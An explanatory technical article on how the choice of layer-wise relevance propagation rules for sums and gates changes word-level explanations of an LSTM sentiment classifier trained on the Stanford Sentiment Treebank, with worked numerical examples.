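# Layer-wise relevance propagation rules for recurrent sentiment models, and how the choice of rule changes which words appear to matter

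## What does layer-wise relevance propagation compute for a sentiment classifier?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It starts from the score the network computed for one class and works backwards through the layers to assign a number to each input. A sentiment classifier sorts texts by how favourable they are, and its inputs are words, so LRP gives each word a signed number. This is roughly how much a word such as "thrilling" or "not" added to or subtracted from the score for "very positive" in the sentence being classified.

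The relevance scores that LRP assigns to words depend on the network and the sentence, but also on the rules the user chooses. A network is a long chain of small calculations, and for some of them there are several defensible rules for dividing a result among its inputs. Changing the rule can change which words rank highest for the same prediction. The problem is worse in recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry a memory from one word to the next, because they multiply pairs of values together and the original version of LRP had no specific rule for that.

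*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for images, dividing a classifier's output among the pixels, and tested it on handwritten digits and photographs. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) applied it to text, using a convolutional network (one that slides small filters along the words) that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) extended it to recurrent sentiment models by proposing a rule for the multiplications, which it tested on movie reviews. The same year, Ding and colleagues proposed a different rule for multiplications in their work on machine translation. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and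 colleagues, 2019) later compared the competing rules.

### The reviews and the model

Much of the evidence on LRP for recurrent sentiment models comes from one trained network and one dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the dataset, which contains 11,855 sentences from review excerpts on Rotten Tomatoes. A parser broke the sentences into 215,154 grammatical phrases, and three people rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions. Most raters stopped at one of five positions, so the usual task has five classes: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive. A binary version leaves out the neutral sentences. The standard split has 8,544 sentences for training, 1,101 for tuning and 2,210 for testing.

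Li, Chen and colleagues trained the network and made it public in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), which later work usually dates to 2016 because it appeared at a conference that June. They trained on phrases as well as full sentences, so the network had to fit the effect of "not" on two or three words as well as on whole reviews. When they plotted the vectors that their models computed for short phrases, "not good" was among the negative words, and so, roughly, was "not bad".

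The network is a bi-directional LSTM with one hidden layer. Li and colleagues reported that it classified 48.8% of test sentences correctly in the five-class task and 87.8% in the binary task. In their Copenhagen paper, Arras and colleagues measured 46.3% and 82.9% on the released copy, which they used for the relevance experiments. Because this copy misclassifies more than half of the sentences in the five-class task, an odd-looking explanation may be a faithful account of an odd decision. Arras and colleagues warn in the same paper that explanations can only be as good as the underlying classifier.

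### What the network calculates

A neural network works on numbers, so a lookup table first replaces each word with a vector, its word embedding. Here every embedding has 60 numbers, so a 20-word sentence enters the network as 1,200 numbers. Words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. This can be a problem for sentiment classification, because "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts. Socher and colleagues describe this weakness in vectors learned from context alone, and note that further training on the task itself can help.

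An LSTM (long short-term memory network) takes in the embeddings one at a time. After word $t$ it holds two vectors, a cell state $c_t$, which is its memory, and a hidden state $h_t$, which is the part of the memory that it exposes to the rest of the network. In the model of Li and colleagues each has 60 numbers. With $x_t$ for the embedding of word $t$, the Copenhagen paper gives the update as:

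$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + U_c x_t + b_c) && \text{cell input}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
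\end{aligned}
$$

Training sets the weights in the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the constants, called biases, in the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The memory starts at zero.

Each of the first four lines computes a weighted sum of the current word and the previous hidden state, then applies a squashing function. The last two lines use the four results differently. The cell input $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new candidate content for the cell's memory, and it can be positive or negative. The three gates are multipliers between 0 and 1. The input gate scales the new content, the forget gate scales the old memory, and the output gate scales what leaves the cell. The value that a gate multiplies is called its signal.

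If an LSTM memory cell holds 0.8 and the next word produces a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a cell input of −0.6, the new cell state is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42. With an output gate of 0.5, the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(0.42), or about 0.20. The cell keeps 0.72 of its old value, and the new word lowers that by 0.30. If the forget gate stays near 1 for a whole sentence, the first word can count as much as the last, which is what made LSTMs attractive for language.

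A bi-directional LSTM consists of two such networks with separate weights. One processes the sentence from left to right and the other from right to left. Their final hidden states, 60 numbers each, form one vector of 120, and a linear output layer turns that vector into a score for each class $k$:

$$S_k = w_k^\top \, [\overrightarrow{h}_T \,;\, \overleftarrow{h}_T] + b_k$$

The classifier produces five such scores, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function converts them into five probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

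### From one score to a number per word

LRP begins with a choice of target class, the class whose score the user wants to explain. The relevance of that output neuron is its raw score $S_k$, and the other four outputs get zero. From there the method goes down layer by layer. A neuron $j$ that has relevance $R_j$ sends a message $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ to every neuron $i$ that fed into it, and the relevance of a lower neuron is the sum of the messages that reach it:

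$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

The equation on the left is the conservation property, which means that a neuron passes down exactly as much relevance as it received. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare it to Kirchhoff's law for electric current, which states that the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. If the property holds at every neuron, it holds for every layer and for the whole network, so the relevance of all the inputs adds up to $S_k$. In practice, a little relevance is lost. A bias has no neurons below it, so any relevance assigned to it goes no further. Many rules also add a small constant to a denominator to keep it away from zero, and this constant absorbs some more.

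At the bottom, each of the 60 numbers in each embedding has a relevance $R_{t,d}$. Nobody wants to read 1,200 of them, and a single coordinate of an embedding seldom means anything to a person. The usual step is to add them up for each word:

$$R_t = \sum_{d=1}^{60} R_{t,d}$$

In a bi-directional model, each word's embedding feeds both LSTMs, so the word's relevance includes the relevance passed back through both. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the sentence is.

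A positive $R_t$ means that the word contributed to the target class's score, a negative $R_t$ means that it counted against that class, and a value near zero means that it mattered little. In the Copenhagen paper's example "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre", with "very positive" as the target class, "worthy" has positive relevance and "difficult" has negative relevance.

The sign of a word's relevance depends on the target class, so the same word can be positive for one class and negative for another. One test review advises readers to cross a film off their "must-see list". Its label is "very negative", but the network predicted "very positive". With the true class as target, "must-see" and "list" get negative relevance, which means they counted against the correct answer. An explanation for the predicted class divides a different score, computed with different output weights.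 Arras, Osman and colleagues used the true class in their word-removal experiments, but they recommend the predicted class for understanding an individual decision, because the model is most confident in that class.

Because LRP starts from the raw score rather than the probability, it can assign positive relevance for the target class to a word that has no effect on the probabilities. The softmax function responds only to differences between scores, so a word that raised all five scores by the same amount would leave every probability unchanged. An LRP explanation therefore accounts for the size of one score, but not directly for why that score was higher than the other four.

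Conservation is a weak requirement, so the quality of an explanation depends on the particular rule. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a score of 2. One rule could assign them relevances of 3 and −1. Another could split the 2 in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 2, but the second makes an input that lowered the score appear to have raised it. Bach and colleagues make this point with a general linear classifier, and they accordingly define LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures can satisfy.

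### Where the choices arise inside an LSTM

The equations above use four kinds of operation: the weighted sum, the squashing function, the product of a gate and its signal, and the addition of new memory to old in the cell state.

LRP needs no choice of rule at the squashing function. The function has one input and one output, so conservation requires all the relevance of the output to go to the input, and LRP passes it on unchanged. Bach and colleagues add that the function's shape does not matter at this step if the relevance at its output is fixed. The shape still matters indirectly, because the size of the squashed value affects how much relevance the neuron receives from the layer above.

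Accumulation adds two terms, such as the 0.72 and −0.30 in the example, so any rule for weighted sums covers it. The user therefore has to choose only two rules, a sum rule and a gate rule. A sum rule divides relevance among the inputs of a weighted sum, for example in proportion to what each contributed. A gate rule divides relevance between a gate and its signal, and the proposals range from an equal split to giving the signal everything.

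The pass through the last time step of the left-to-right LSTM shows how often each decision comes into play:

1. A sum rule divides $S_k$ among the 120 numbers of the two final hidden states. The left-to-right LSTM takes over the relevance of its own 60.
2. Each hidden value is an output gate times a squashed cell state. A gate rule divides the relevance between them, and the cell state's part passes through the $\tanh$ unchanged.
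3. The cell state $c_T$ is a sum of retained memory and new content, so a sum rule applies.
4. Both of those terms are products, so the gate rule applies twice more, once with $c_{T-1}$ as the signal and once with $\tilde{c}_T$.
5. The relevance of $\tilde{c}_T$ passes through another $\tanh$, and a sum rule divides it among the last word's embedding, the previous hidden state and the bias.

The relevance that reaches the embedding belongs to the last word. The relevance that reaches $h_{T-1}$ and $c_{T-1}$ passes to the previous time step, where the procedure repeats until it arrives at the first word. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) follows the same derivation and notes that the old cell state gets relevance both through the new cell state and through the old hidden state. If the gate rule gives the gates a share, there are more routes, because each gate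 is a squashed weighted sum of the word and the previous hidden state, so its share also passes back to the words.

A 20-word sentence involves 60 layers of gate products in each direction. Even a small difference between two gate rules can compound across these layers, and the relevance of an early word passes through nearly all of them.

The procedure works the same way for the right-to-left LSTM, but in the opposite order. Arras and colleagues measured where relevance fell in the 1,104 test sentences with at least 19 words, using absolute values so that positive and negative relevance would not cancel. For four of the five classes, most of it fell in the second half of the sentence. They suggest this may be because longer reviews introduce the film first and judge it at the end. For the neutral class, the distribution was nearly symmetric, with most relevance on the last words that each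 LSTM processed.

### The methods that serve as comparisons

Several other methods also assign a number to each word, and the experiments on LRP rules use them as yardsticks.

The squared gradient, also called sensitivity analysis, takes the derivative of the score with respect to each embedding coordinate and sums the squares for each word: $R_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} S_k \rVert^2$. It measures how strongly the score would react to a small change in the word. Li and colleagues instead used the absolute value of the derivative, displayed coordinate by coordinate. Neither version can be negative, so neither can mark a word as evidence against a class. They also don't measure a word's contribution to the score. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) illustrates this with a linear model, where the squared gradient for an input is its squared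 weight, whether or not the feature is present. Li and colleagues ran into a related limit. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the gradients of a simple recurrent network highlighted only the second clause, although the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative.

Gradient × Input, which is sometimes mistaken for LRP, multiplies each derivative by the value of its coordinate and adds the products. The result, $R_t = (\nabla_{x_t} S_k)^\top x_t$, can be positive or negative. According to *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), the two methods give the same relevances under one common LRP sum rule as its stabilising constant goes to zero, provided every nonlinearity in the network is a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero. The equivalence fails for an LSTM, which has $\tanh$,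 $\sigma$ and gate products instead.

Occlusion replaces one word's embedding with zeros, runs the network again, and records how much the target class's score or probability falls. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this kind of erasure to words and phrases in sentiment models, and also to single embedding dimensions and hidden units. The method is easy to understand, but it needs a separate forward pass for each word, and the altered sentence may be unlike anything in the training data.

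Contextual decomposition, introduced in *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018), works during the forward pass. It splits every hidden state into $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$, where $\beta_t$ stems from a chosen word or phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ involves anything else. The phrase's score is the output layer's response to the final $\beta_T$. Because the method can score whole phrases, in a review that contains "used to be my favorite" it rates "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. It too needs a separate run for every word or phrase.

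## How is relevance divided at a weighted sum?

All the sum rules start from the same quantities. A neuron $j$ multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$, and the product $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ is that input's contribution. The neuron's total is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, where $b_j$ is its bias. Each rule turns the neuron's relevance $R_j$ into a message $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ for each input.

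A neuron with two inputs can show how the rules differ. Its inputs contribute 3 and −2 and it has no bias, so its total is 1. Its relevance is also 1.

### The plain rule

The plain rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

The input that contributed 3 gets a relevance of 3, and the input that contributed −2 gets −2. These add up to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. It is also called LRP-0, for example in *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), a paper on the uncertainty of explanations.

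The messages can become very large when the denominator is close to zero. If the second input had contributed −2.99, the total would be 0.01 and the messages would be 300 and −299. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) regard division by small values as the main drawback of current LRP methods. Their alternative for image networks avoids most of these divisions, but it conserves relevance only up to a multiplicative factor.

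Dividing by a tiny total is less dangerous than it looks if the plain rule applies all the way down from the output, because a neuron with a tiny total then tends to have a tiny relevance too. Suppose a neuron's relevance is its total times some factor, $R_j = z_j c_j$. This holds at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the factor is 1. The small denominator then cancels, and the message to input $i$ is $z_{ij} c_j$. The messages reaching input $i$ add up to $x_i \sum_j w_{ij} c_j$, which is again a value times a factor, so the pattern continues in the next layer down. It also holds through the $\tanh$ function, since $|\tanh(z)| \le |z|$.

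Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove the equivalent result for a single linear layer. If Gradient × Input gives the relevance at the layer's output, the plain rule and Gradient × Input also give the same relevance at its input. A program can therefore apply the rule by computing Gradient × Input, without dividing anything.

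The function $\sigma$ is an exception, because $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5. A gate whose weighted sum is close to zero still has a value of about one half, so its relevance can be large even though the sum is tiny. If a gate rule assigns relevance to such a gate, the plain rule divides that relevance by the tiny sum.

### What epsilon absorbs

The epsilon rule adds a stabilising constant to the plain rule's denominator. In the form that Arras and colleagues give in their 2019 chapter on LSTMs, it is:

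$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

With an epsilon of 0.25, the example neuron's denominator is 1.25, and the messages are 2.4 and −1.6. They add up to 0.8, so the rule does not quite conserve relevance, and 0.2 is lost.

A neuron passes on a fraction $|z_j| / (|z_j| + \epsilon)$ of its relevance, where $z_j$ is its total. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, a neuron with a total of 10 would lose about 2% of its relevance, and one with a total of 0.05 would lose five sixths. Epsilon therefore removes relevance mostly where the contributions were weak or nearly cancelled each other. Arras and colleagues note that a large epsilon tends to keep only the most salient parts of an explanation.

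The sign of the epsilon term in the denominator matters for LSTMs. Some papers on image networks leave the sign out and add epsilon directly. For a neuron with a total of −1, adding 0.25 makes the denominator −0.75, which increases the relevance by a third, although epsilon is meant to reduce it.

For the sentiment model, Arras and colleagues set epsilon to 0.001 in both the Copenhagen paper and the 2019 chapter. This causes only a tiny loss of relevance at one neuron, but the losses accumulate over a sentence. In a 20-word sentence, the longest route from the score back to the first word passes through 41 weighted sums, one at the output layer and two for each word (the cell state and the cell input). If each sum were 0.1, about two thirds of the relevance on that route would survive. On a toy arithmetic task, Arras and colleagues needed no stabiliser and set epsilon to zero.

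They made one exception on the sentiment model. For LRP-prop, a gate rule with its own denominator, they tried seven values between 0.001 and 1 and took the smallest that was numerically stable, which was 0.2, or 200 times the usual value. The need for a larger value may come from that rule's denominator, the problem with relevance inside gates described above, or both.

### What happens to the bias

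LRP rules usually treat the bias as an extra input with a constant value of 1, so it receives a proportional share of relevance that never reaches a word.

If the example neuron had a bias of 1, its total would be 2, and the plain rule would assign 1.5 and −1 to the two inputs and 0.5 to the bias. The inputs together would hold only half of the neuron's relevance. Arras and colleagues (2025) suggest checking an implementation by setting every bias to zero. The input relevances should then add up to the score, so a mismatch would point to a mistake in the code.

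The Copenhagen paper tested an alternative that shares the bias out. Its full formula is:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \dfrac{\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j) + \delta\, b_j}{N}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs. With $\delta = 0$, the default, the bias keeps its share of the relevance. With $\delta = 1$, that share is divided equally among the inputs, and the messages add up to exactly $R_j$. The formula also returns epsilon's share to the inputs, because epsilon appears in the numerator as well. For the example neuron without a bias and with an epsilon of 0.25, the formula gives messages of 2.5 and −1.5, which add up to 1. The later papers drop this correction, so in their version both epsilon and the bias absorb relevance.

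Arras and colleagues compared the two settings by deleting up to five words per sentence in order of relevance and tracking the model's accuracy. The version with $\delta = 1$, which conserves relevance exactly, did slightly worse than the default, but the test used a single network. They recommend the default.

The formula suggests a possible reason. Each weighted sum inside this LSTM has 120 inputs, 60 from the current word's embedding and 60 from the previous hidden state, so sharing the bias equally sends half of its relevance to the current word, whether that word is "the" or "horrible". Equal sharing can also change the sign of an input's relevance. If the example neuron had a bias of 5, the input that contributed −2 would receive about −0.33 under the default and about +0.08 with $\delta = 1$.

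### Separating positive from negative contributions

The alpha-beta rule divides relevance within two separate groups. With $z_{ij}^+ = \max(z_{ij}, 0)$ and $z_{ij}^- = \min(z_{ij}, 0)$, it is:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}^+} \;-\; \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Both fractions are positive or zero, since a negative number divided by a negative sum is positive. The positive contributors together get $\alpha R_j$ and the negative contributors together get $-\beta R_j$. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write the same rule with a single parameter by setting $\alpha = 1 + \beta$, which is why some papers call it a beta rule.

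With alpha 2 and beta 1, the example neuron's inputs get 2 and −1. With alpha 1 and beta 0, they get 1 and 0 because the negative part is dropped. Both versions conserve relevance here, but either can fail to when all the contributions have the same sign. For example, if all of a neuron's inputs contributed positively and the program treats the fraction for the missing negative inputs as zero, the neuron passes on $\alpha R_j$, which is twice its relevance when alpha is 2.

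The alpha-beta rule ignores the relative size of the positive and negative contributions. If the contributions were 3 and −0.01, the plain rule would divide one unit of relevance into about 1.003 and −0.003, whereas alpha 2 and beta 1 would divide it into 2 and −1. The second input would get half as much relevance as the first in magnitude, despite having almost no influence on the sum.

Setting alpha to 1 and beta to 0 is a common default for image networks. It leaves no parameter to tune, and every relevance it assigns has the same sign as the score. The shared sign is a drawback for sentiment. When the score for "very positive" is above zero, no word can get negative relevance, so the rule can't mark "difficult" as evidence against that class.

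Methods also differ in how they treat the bias. The 2025 transformer study includes a positive bias in the denominator, so the bias absorbs a share of the relevance. Binder and colleagues set the biases to zero during the backward pass.

The gamma rule lies between the plain rule and alpha 1 / beta 0. It keeps all contributions in one sum but gives extra weight to the positive ones:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{k} \left( z_{kj} + \gamma z_{kj}^+ \right)}\, R_j$$

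With a gamma of 0.25, the contribution of 3 counts as 3.75 and the denominator is 1.75. The messages are about 2.14 and −1.14, which add up to 1. At a gamma of 0, the rule is the same as the plain one, and as gamma grows it approaches alpha 1 / beta 0. At a gamma of 100, the messages are roughly 1.007 and −0.007.

### Absolute values in the denominator

Another way to avoid a vanishing denominator is to add up the sizes of the contributions and ignore their signs:

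$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} |z_{kj}|}\, R_j$$

The denominator for the example neuron is 5, so the messages are 0.6 and −0.4. No message can be larger than $R_j$, but they add up to only 0.2, so four fifths of the relevance is lost at this one neuron. The rule conserves relevance only if all contributions are positive.

Two published methods for image networks build on absolute values, and both behave differently from this formula. The first is relative absolute magnitude LRP, or absLRP, which Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It keeps only the positive contributions and divides by the absolute value of their total together with the negative ones:

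$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{|\sum_{k} z_{kj}| + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

If epsilon is negligible, the example neuron's inputs get 3 and 0, three times the relevance that came in.

Vukadin and colleagues motivate absLRP with a small network that has two inputs, both equal to 1, and two hidden neurons. The inputs contribute 2 and −1 to the first hidden neuron, and −5 and 6 to the second. Both hidden neurons have the value 1, and the output is 2. The alpha 1 / beta 0 rule gives the two inputs equal relevance. They object that the second hidden neuron receives much larger contributions. absLRP gives the first input a quarter of the relevance and the second input three quarters.

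That is an improvement on an equal split, but absLRP still reports the first input as supporting the output when it lowered it. If the output just adds the two hidden values, the first input contributes 2 − 5 = −3 in total and the second contributes −1 + 6 = 5, which are exactly the numbers the plain rule gives. This error may be acceptable for locating a dog in a photograph, but a reader of film reviews wants to know which words counted against the verdict.

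The second method comes from *Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019). It first gives the positive contributors the full relevance, then gives the negative contributors a positive amount scaled by their share of the absolute total, and finally subtracts the surplus evenly from all active inputs. The example neuron's inputs first get 1 and 0.4, then 0.8 and 0.2 after the subtraction, which add up to 1. Under this method, low or negative relevance means that an input had comparatively little influence in either direction, so the sign no longer separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

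In the LSTM literature, the name LRP-abs refers to a rule for gates, not weighted sums. The 2019 papers that test it apply the epsilon rule to weighted sums.

### Why negative cell values are a problem

The family of rules that includes alpha 1 / beta 0 and gamma comes from rectifier networks. Rectifiers block negative totals, so a neuron is active only when its total is positive. The inputs that contributed positively made it active, so it makes sense to favour them.

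An LSTM's cell input and hidden state can be negative, and a negative value can support the class. If a hidden unit has the value −0.5 and the output layer multiplies it by −2, it adds 1 to the class score. The inputs that pushed the unit below zero therefore supported the class, and those that pushed it up counted against the class.

Reversing the signs in the example neuron shows how each rule handles this. The inputs now contribute −3 and 2, the total is −1, and the relevance is still 1.

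| Rule | Contributions 3 and −2 | Total | Contributions −3 and 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 and −2 | 1 | 3 and −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon, 0.25 | 2.4 and −1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 and −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Alpha 2 / beta 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 | −1 and 2 | 1 |
| Alpha 1 / beta 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Gamma, 0.25 | 2.14 and −1.14 | 1 | 6 and −5 | 1 |
| Absolute denominator | 0.6 and −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 and 0.4 | −0.2 |

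The plain and epsilon rules give the same result for both neurons. Alpha 2 / beta 1 reverses the explanation, giving negative relevance to the input that contributed most to the outcome. Alpha 1 / beta 0 assigns all the relevance to the input that worked against the outcome. The gamma rule keeps the right signs, but its messages become much larger because the extra weight on the positive contribution pulls the negative total towards zero. At a gamma of 0.5 the denominator is zero, and above that the signs flip as well. For a related reason, Binder and colleagues' results on the gamma rule require gamma to be large enough to limit the negative contributions.

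The sign of an LSTM memory cell is also arbitrary. If we reverse the sign of all the weights and the bias that feed a cell input, and of every weight applied to the corresponding hidden value, the gates keep the same values and the network computes the same scores for every sentence. The plain and epsilon rules also give every word the same relevance as before. The alpha-beta and gamma rules generally do not, so their ranking of the words can depend on a detail of training that has no effect on any prediction.

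The cell state is a sum of only two terms, old memory and new content, which often have the same sign. If both are negative, alpha 1 / beta 0 passes on no relevance, so everything the cell stored about earlier words drops out of the explanation. In the same case, alpha 2 / beta 1 passes on the relevance with its sign reversed.

Swapping the two groups whenever a total is negative would make the rule always favour inputs whose contributions have the same sign as the total, but relevance would still grow from one sum to the next.

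### How relevance can grow with sentence length

At a neuron with contributions of both signs, the alpha-beta rule assigns $(1+\beta)R_j$ to the positive contributions and $-\beta R_j$ to the negative ones. These shares sum to $R_j$, but their absolute values sum to $(1+2\beta)\,|R_j|$, which is $3\,|R_j|$ when $\beta = 1$. The absolute values grow by less at a neuron with contributions of only one sign. After $L$ weighted sums in a row, the sum of the absolute relevances is therefore at most $(1+2\beta)^L$ times the score.

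An LSTM's depth depends on the length of the text, whereas an image network has the same number of layers for every picture. If relevance stays in the memory cell all the way back to the first word of a 20-word sentence, it passes through 22 sums, and the ceiling is $3^{22}$, or about 31 billion. The longest route has 41 sums, which raises the ceiling to about $3.6 \times 10^{19}$.

Relevance in real explanations should stay far below these ceilings, because positive and negative messages cancel when they meet at the same neuron. But this cancellation leaves small differences between large numbers, which are a poor basis for ranking words. Early words are affected most. Setting beta to 0 makes the factor 1 and removes the problem, but it also removes all negative evidence.

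Binder and colleagues prove similar bounds for feed-forward networks. Their bounds grow by a factor of $2(1+\beta)$ per layer, which is 4 when beta is 1, so they are somewhat looser than the one above. They see this result as an advantage of the alpha-beta rule because the bound does not depend on the size of the weights. The epsilon rule has no such guarantee, and it can also amplify relevance more at a single neuron. In the example, the plain rule turns the neuron's relevance of 1 into messages with a combined size of 5, compared with 3 for alpha 2 / beta 1.

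Both rules can produce large opposing messages, but the plain rule does so only at neurons whose contributions were large and opposed. Alpha 2 / beta 1 does so at every neuron with contributions of both signs, even if those of one sign are slight. With 120 inputs to each weighted sum inside the LSTM, nearly every neuron will have both signs.

Experiments on images are consistent with this. Binder and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of each of 1,000 photographs and averaged the explanations over two separate sets of copies. They scaled the two averages to the same length, so that only the pattern counted, and measured how far apart they were. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, with noise added to 25 copies per set, the averages for the squared gradient were about 2.2 times as far apart as those for beta 0. Beta 1 had no advantage over the gradient at 25 copies. Its advantage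 appeared only with more copies and reached a factor of 1.3 at 100.

Nam and colleagues describe this cancellation. When they propagated the positive and negative parts separately through an image network, both fell on the same regions of the object. The combined result for alpha 2 / beta 1 was scattered spots where one part happened to outweigh the other. The same cancellation could occur within a word, because its score is the sum of the relevance assigned to the 60 numbers in its embedding.

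### What experiments on text have compared

The arguments above favour the epsilon rule for LSTMs, but they are based on formulas, and there is little experimental evidence on sum rules for text.

Several studies of text networks use the epsilon rule or the plain rule without testing an alternative. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019), which studies convolutional networks, chose epsilon-LRP because it had performed very well in earlier evaluations.

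Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, applied the plain rule to a convolutional network that classified Yelp reviews, consumer complaints and a bank's reports on its customers. They compared it with the signed gradient, not with another sum rule. To test the explanations, they removed whole columns of the word embeddings, starting with those with the highest relevance for the true class.

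On positive Yelp reviews, removing 50 columns chosen by LRP cut accuracy to 44.5%, while removing 50 chosen by gradient left it at 98% and removing 50 at random left it at 99.5%. On negative reviews, removing 50 columns chosen by LRP left accuracy at 99.05%, the same as removing random columns. Xiong and colleagues conclude that LRP is better at finding relevant features, which holds for much of their data but not for the negative reviews. The experiment doesn't show whether another sum rule would have done better.

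The most direct statement on the question is in an appendix to the 2025 transformer study, where Arras and colleagues write that the epsilon rule works well for language, while alpha-beta and gamma suit computer vision better, particularly convolutional layers. They also show how to compute alpha 1 / beta 0 efficiently, "for the sake of completeness". Their experiments on language models use the epsilon rule for linear layers, so they don't measure how alpha-beta would distribute relevance over a text. One of the four papers they cite for the success of epsilon is the 2019 comparison of LSTM explanations, in which Arras and colleagues applied the epsilon rule at every weighted sum and varied only the gate rule. That comparison is good evidence that epsilon can work, but it can't show that epsilon beats other rules for weighted sums, because it didn't include any.

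In these papers, the only direct comparison of sum rules for recurrent sentiment models is the Copenhagen test of how to treat the bias. None of them reports a word-deletion test of the alpha-beta rule on an LSTM, and no such test has turned up elsewhere. The experiment would take little effort, since the trained network and the code for calculating relevance are public.

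## How does relevance pass through a gate?

Credit divides naturally among the inputs to a weighted sum, because each input adds its own amount. In 3 + (−2), removing the 3 lowers the total by 3, whatever the other term is. A product can't be divided this way, because its factors don't add separate amounts. When an LSTM gate of 0.9 multiplies a signal of −0.8, the result is −0.72, and setting either factor to zero removes all of it. By that measure, each factor accounts for the whole −0.72, so together they account for twice the result.

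Derivatives lead to the same double count. The derivative of a product with respect to the gate is the signal, so Gradient × Input assigns 0.9 × (−0.8) to the gate and the same number to the signal. Sending relevance back through a product in this way doubles it. In their 2019 workshop paper, Arras and colleagues criticize a comparison of explanation methods by Ancona and colleagues for using ordinary derivatives at the gates. Because this breaks conservation, they consider the comparison's LRP results for recurrent networks inconclusive.

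We could also start both factors at zero and switch them on one at a time. If the gate comes on first, the product stays at zero until the signal arrives, so the signal gets all the credit for −0.72. In the opposite order the gate gets it, and averaging the two orders gives half to each. But zero is an odd starting point for a gate. If the gate stays at 0.9 and only the signal starts from zero, the signal gets everything. The split therefore depends on the starting values we choose, which arithmetic alone can't determine.

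### Four rules for one product

Let $g$ be the value of the gate, $s$ the value of the signal, and $R_p$ the relevance of their product. The four gate rules that researchers have compared on LSTMs divide $R_p$ as follows:

| Rule | Gate's share of $R_p$ | Signal's share of $R_p$ | Shares for gate 0.9 and signal −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | $0$ | $1$ | 0 and 1 |
| LRP-prop | $\dfrac{g}{g+s}$ | $\dfrac{s}{g+s}$ | 9 and −8 |
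| LRP-abs | $\dfrac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}$ | $\dfrac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}$ | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| LRP-half | $\dfrac{1}{2}$ | $\dfrac{1}{2}$ | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In every row the two shares add up to 1, so all four rules conserve relevance. Depending on the rule, though, the signal receives all of the relevance, half of it, or minus eight times as much.

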